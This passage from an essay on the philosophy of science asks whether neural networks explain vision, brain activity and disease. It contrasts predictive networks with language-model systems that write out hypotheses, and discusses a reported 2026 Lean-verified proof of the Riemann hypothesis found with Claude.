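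Colaço and colleagues do not take sides. They recommend that anyone asking whether a network explains vision first say what they mean by an explanation, which aspect of vision they want to explain, and which features of the network are supposed to explain it. They also recommend asking how much the network explains, since hardly any model explains everything, and how well somebody has to understand the network. Researchers can then test particular claims. Sexton and Love, for instance, replaced a network's activity with activity recorded from brains. Even signals from early visual areas supported the network's performance only when they entered a late layer, which counts against the idea that successive layers match successive visual areas.

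Chirimuuta, who compared the two studies of the motor cortex, thinks that neuroscientists face a trade-off between accurate prediction and understanding. The equations inside a trained network, even if somebody wrote them out, would contain far more terms than older models and be much harder to follow. Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that a model that is hard to understand can still give scientists a better understanding of the brain than a simple one, provided they can interpret it and combine the results with other evidence. That seems right, but it is not a defence of the Negative Thesis, because the interpretation they have in mind is largely the better understanding of networks that Räz and Beisbart call for.

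### Hypotheses and proofs written by language models

In all these cases, the network produced only numbers, labels or moves, so people had to formulate the explanation themselves. Language models can write out an explanation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* distinguishes predictive networks, such as those for protein structures and weather, from language-model systems that search the literature, run programs and propose hypotheses. In one such system, Co-Scientist, several AI agents generate, debate and rank biomedical hypotheses.

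Suppose such a system had written that ibuprofen can damage the stomach and that slow bleeding might explain Ruth's anaemia. Her doctor could read this, put it in her own words and look for an ulcer. She would not need to know how the system arrived at the idea, just as she would not need to know how a colleague did. Beisbart's main difficulty is that scientists do not know whether a network contains an explanation. That difficulty would not arise here, because the system would have written the explanation out. The doctor would still need evidence that it was true, since a language model can write a false explanation just as fluently.

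On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's language model, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and nobody had to understand Claude to establish that the hypothesis is true.

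Mathematicians may not yet understand why the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is true. Reading the first version of the proof at one line per second, without a break, would take more than six months. A version with 76,000 lines, which computer checks also confirmed, appeared five days after the first, according to Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but even that is very long. To understand the result, mathematicians have to find the main ideas in the proof and see how they fit together. They can do that by studying the proof, and learning more about Claude's weights would probably not help.

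The Negative Thesis is therefore easier to defend for language models that write out their results, but Sullivan and her critics were arguing about networks trained to predict or classify, such as Deep Patient. Success with written proofs does not show that anyone can explain a disease with a network that returns only a risk score. A doctor could ask a language model why such a network gave a patient a high score. The answer would be a hypothesis she could read, but somebody would have to examine the network to find out whether the hypothesis was right about how it produced the score, and examine patients to find out whether the hypothesis was right about the disease.
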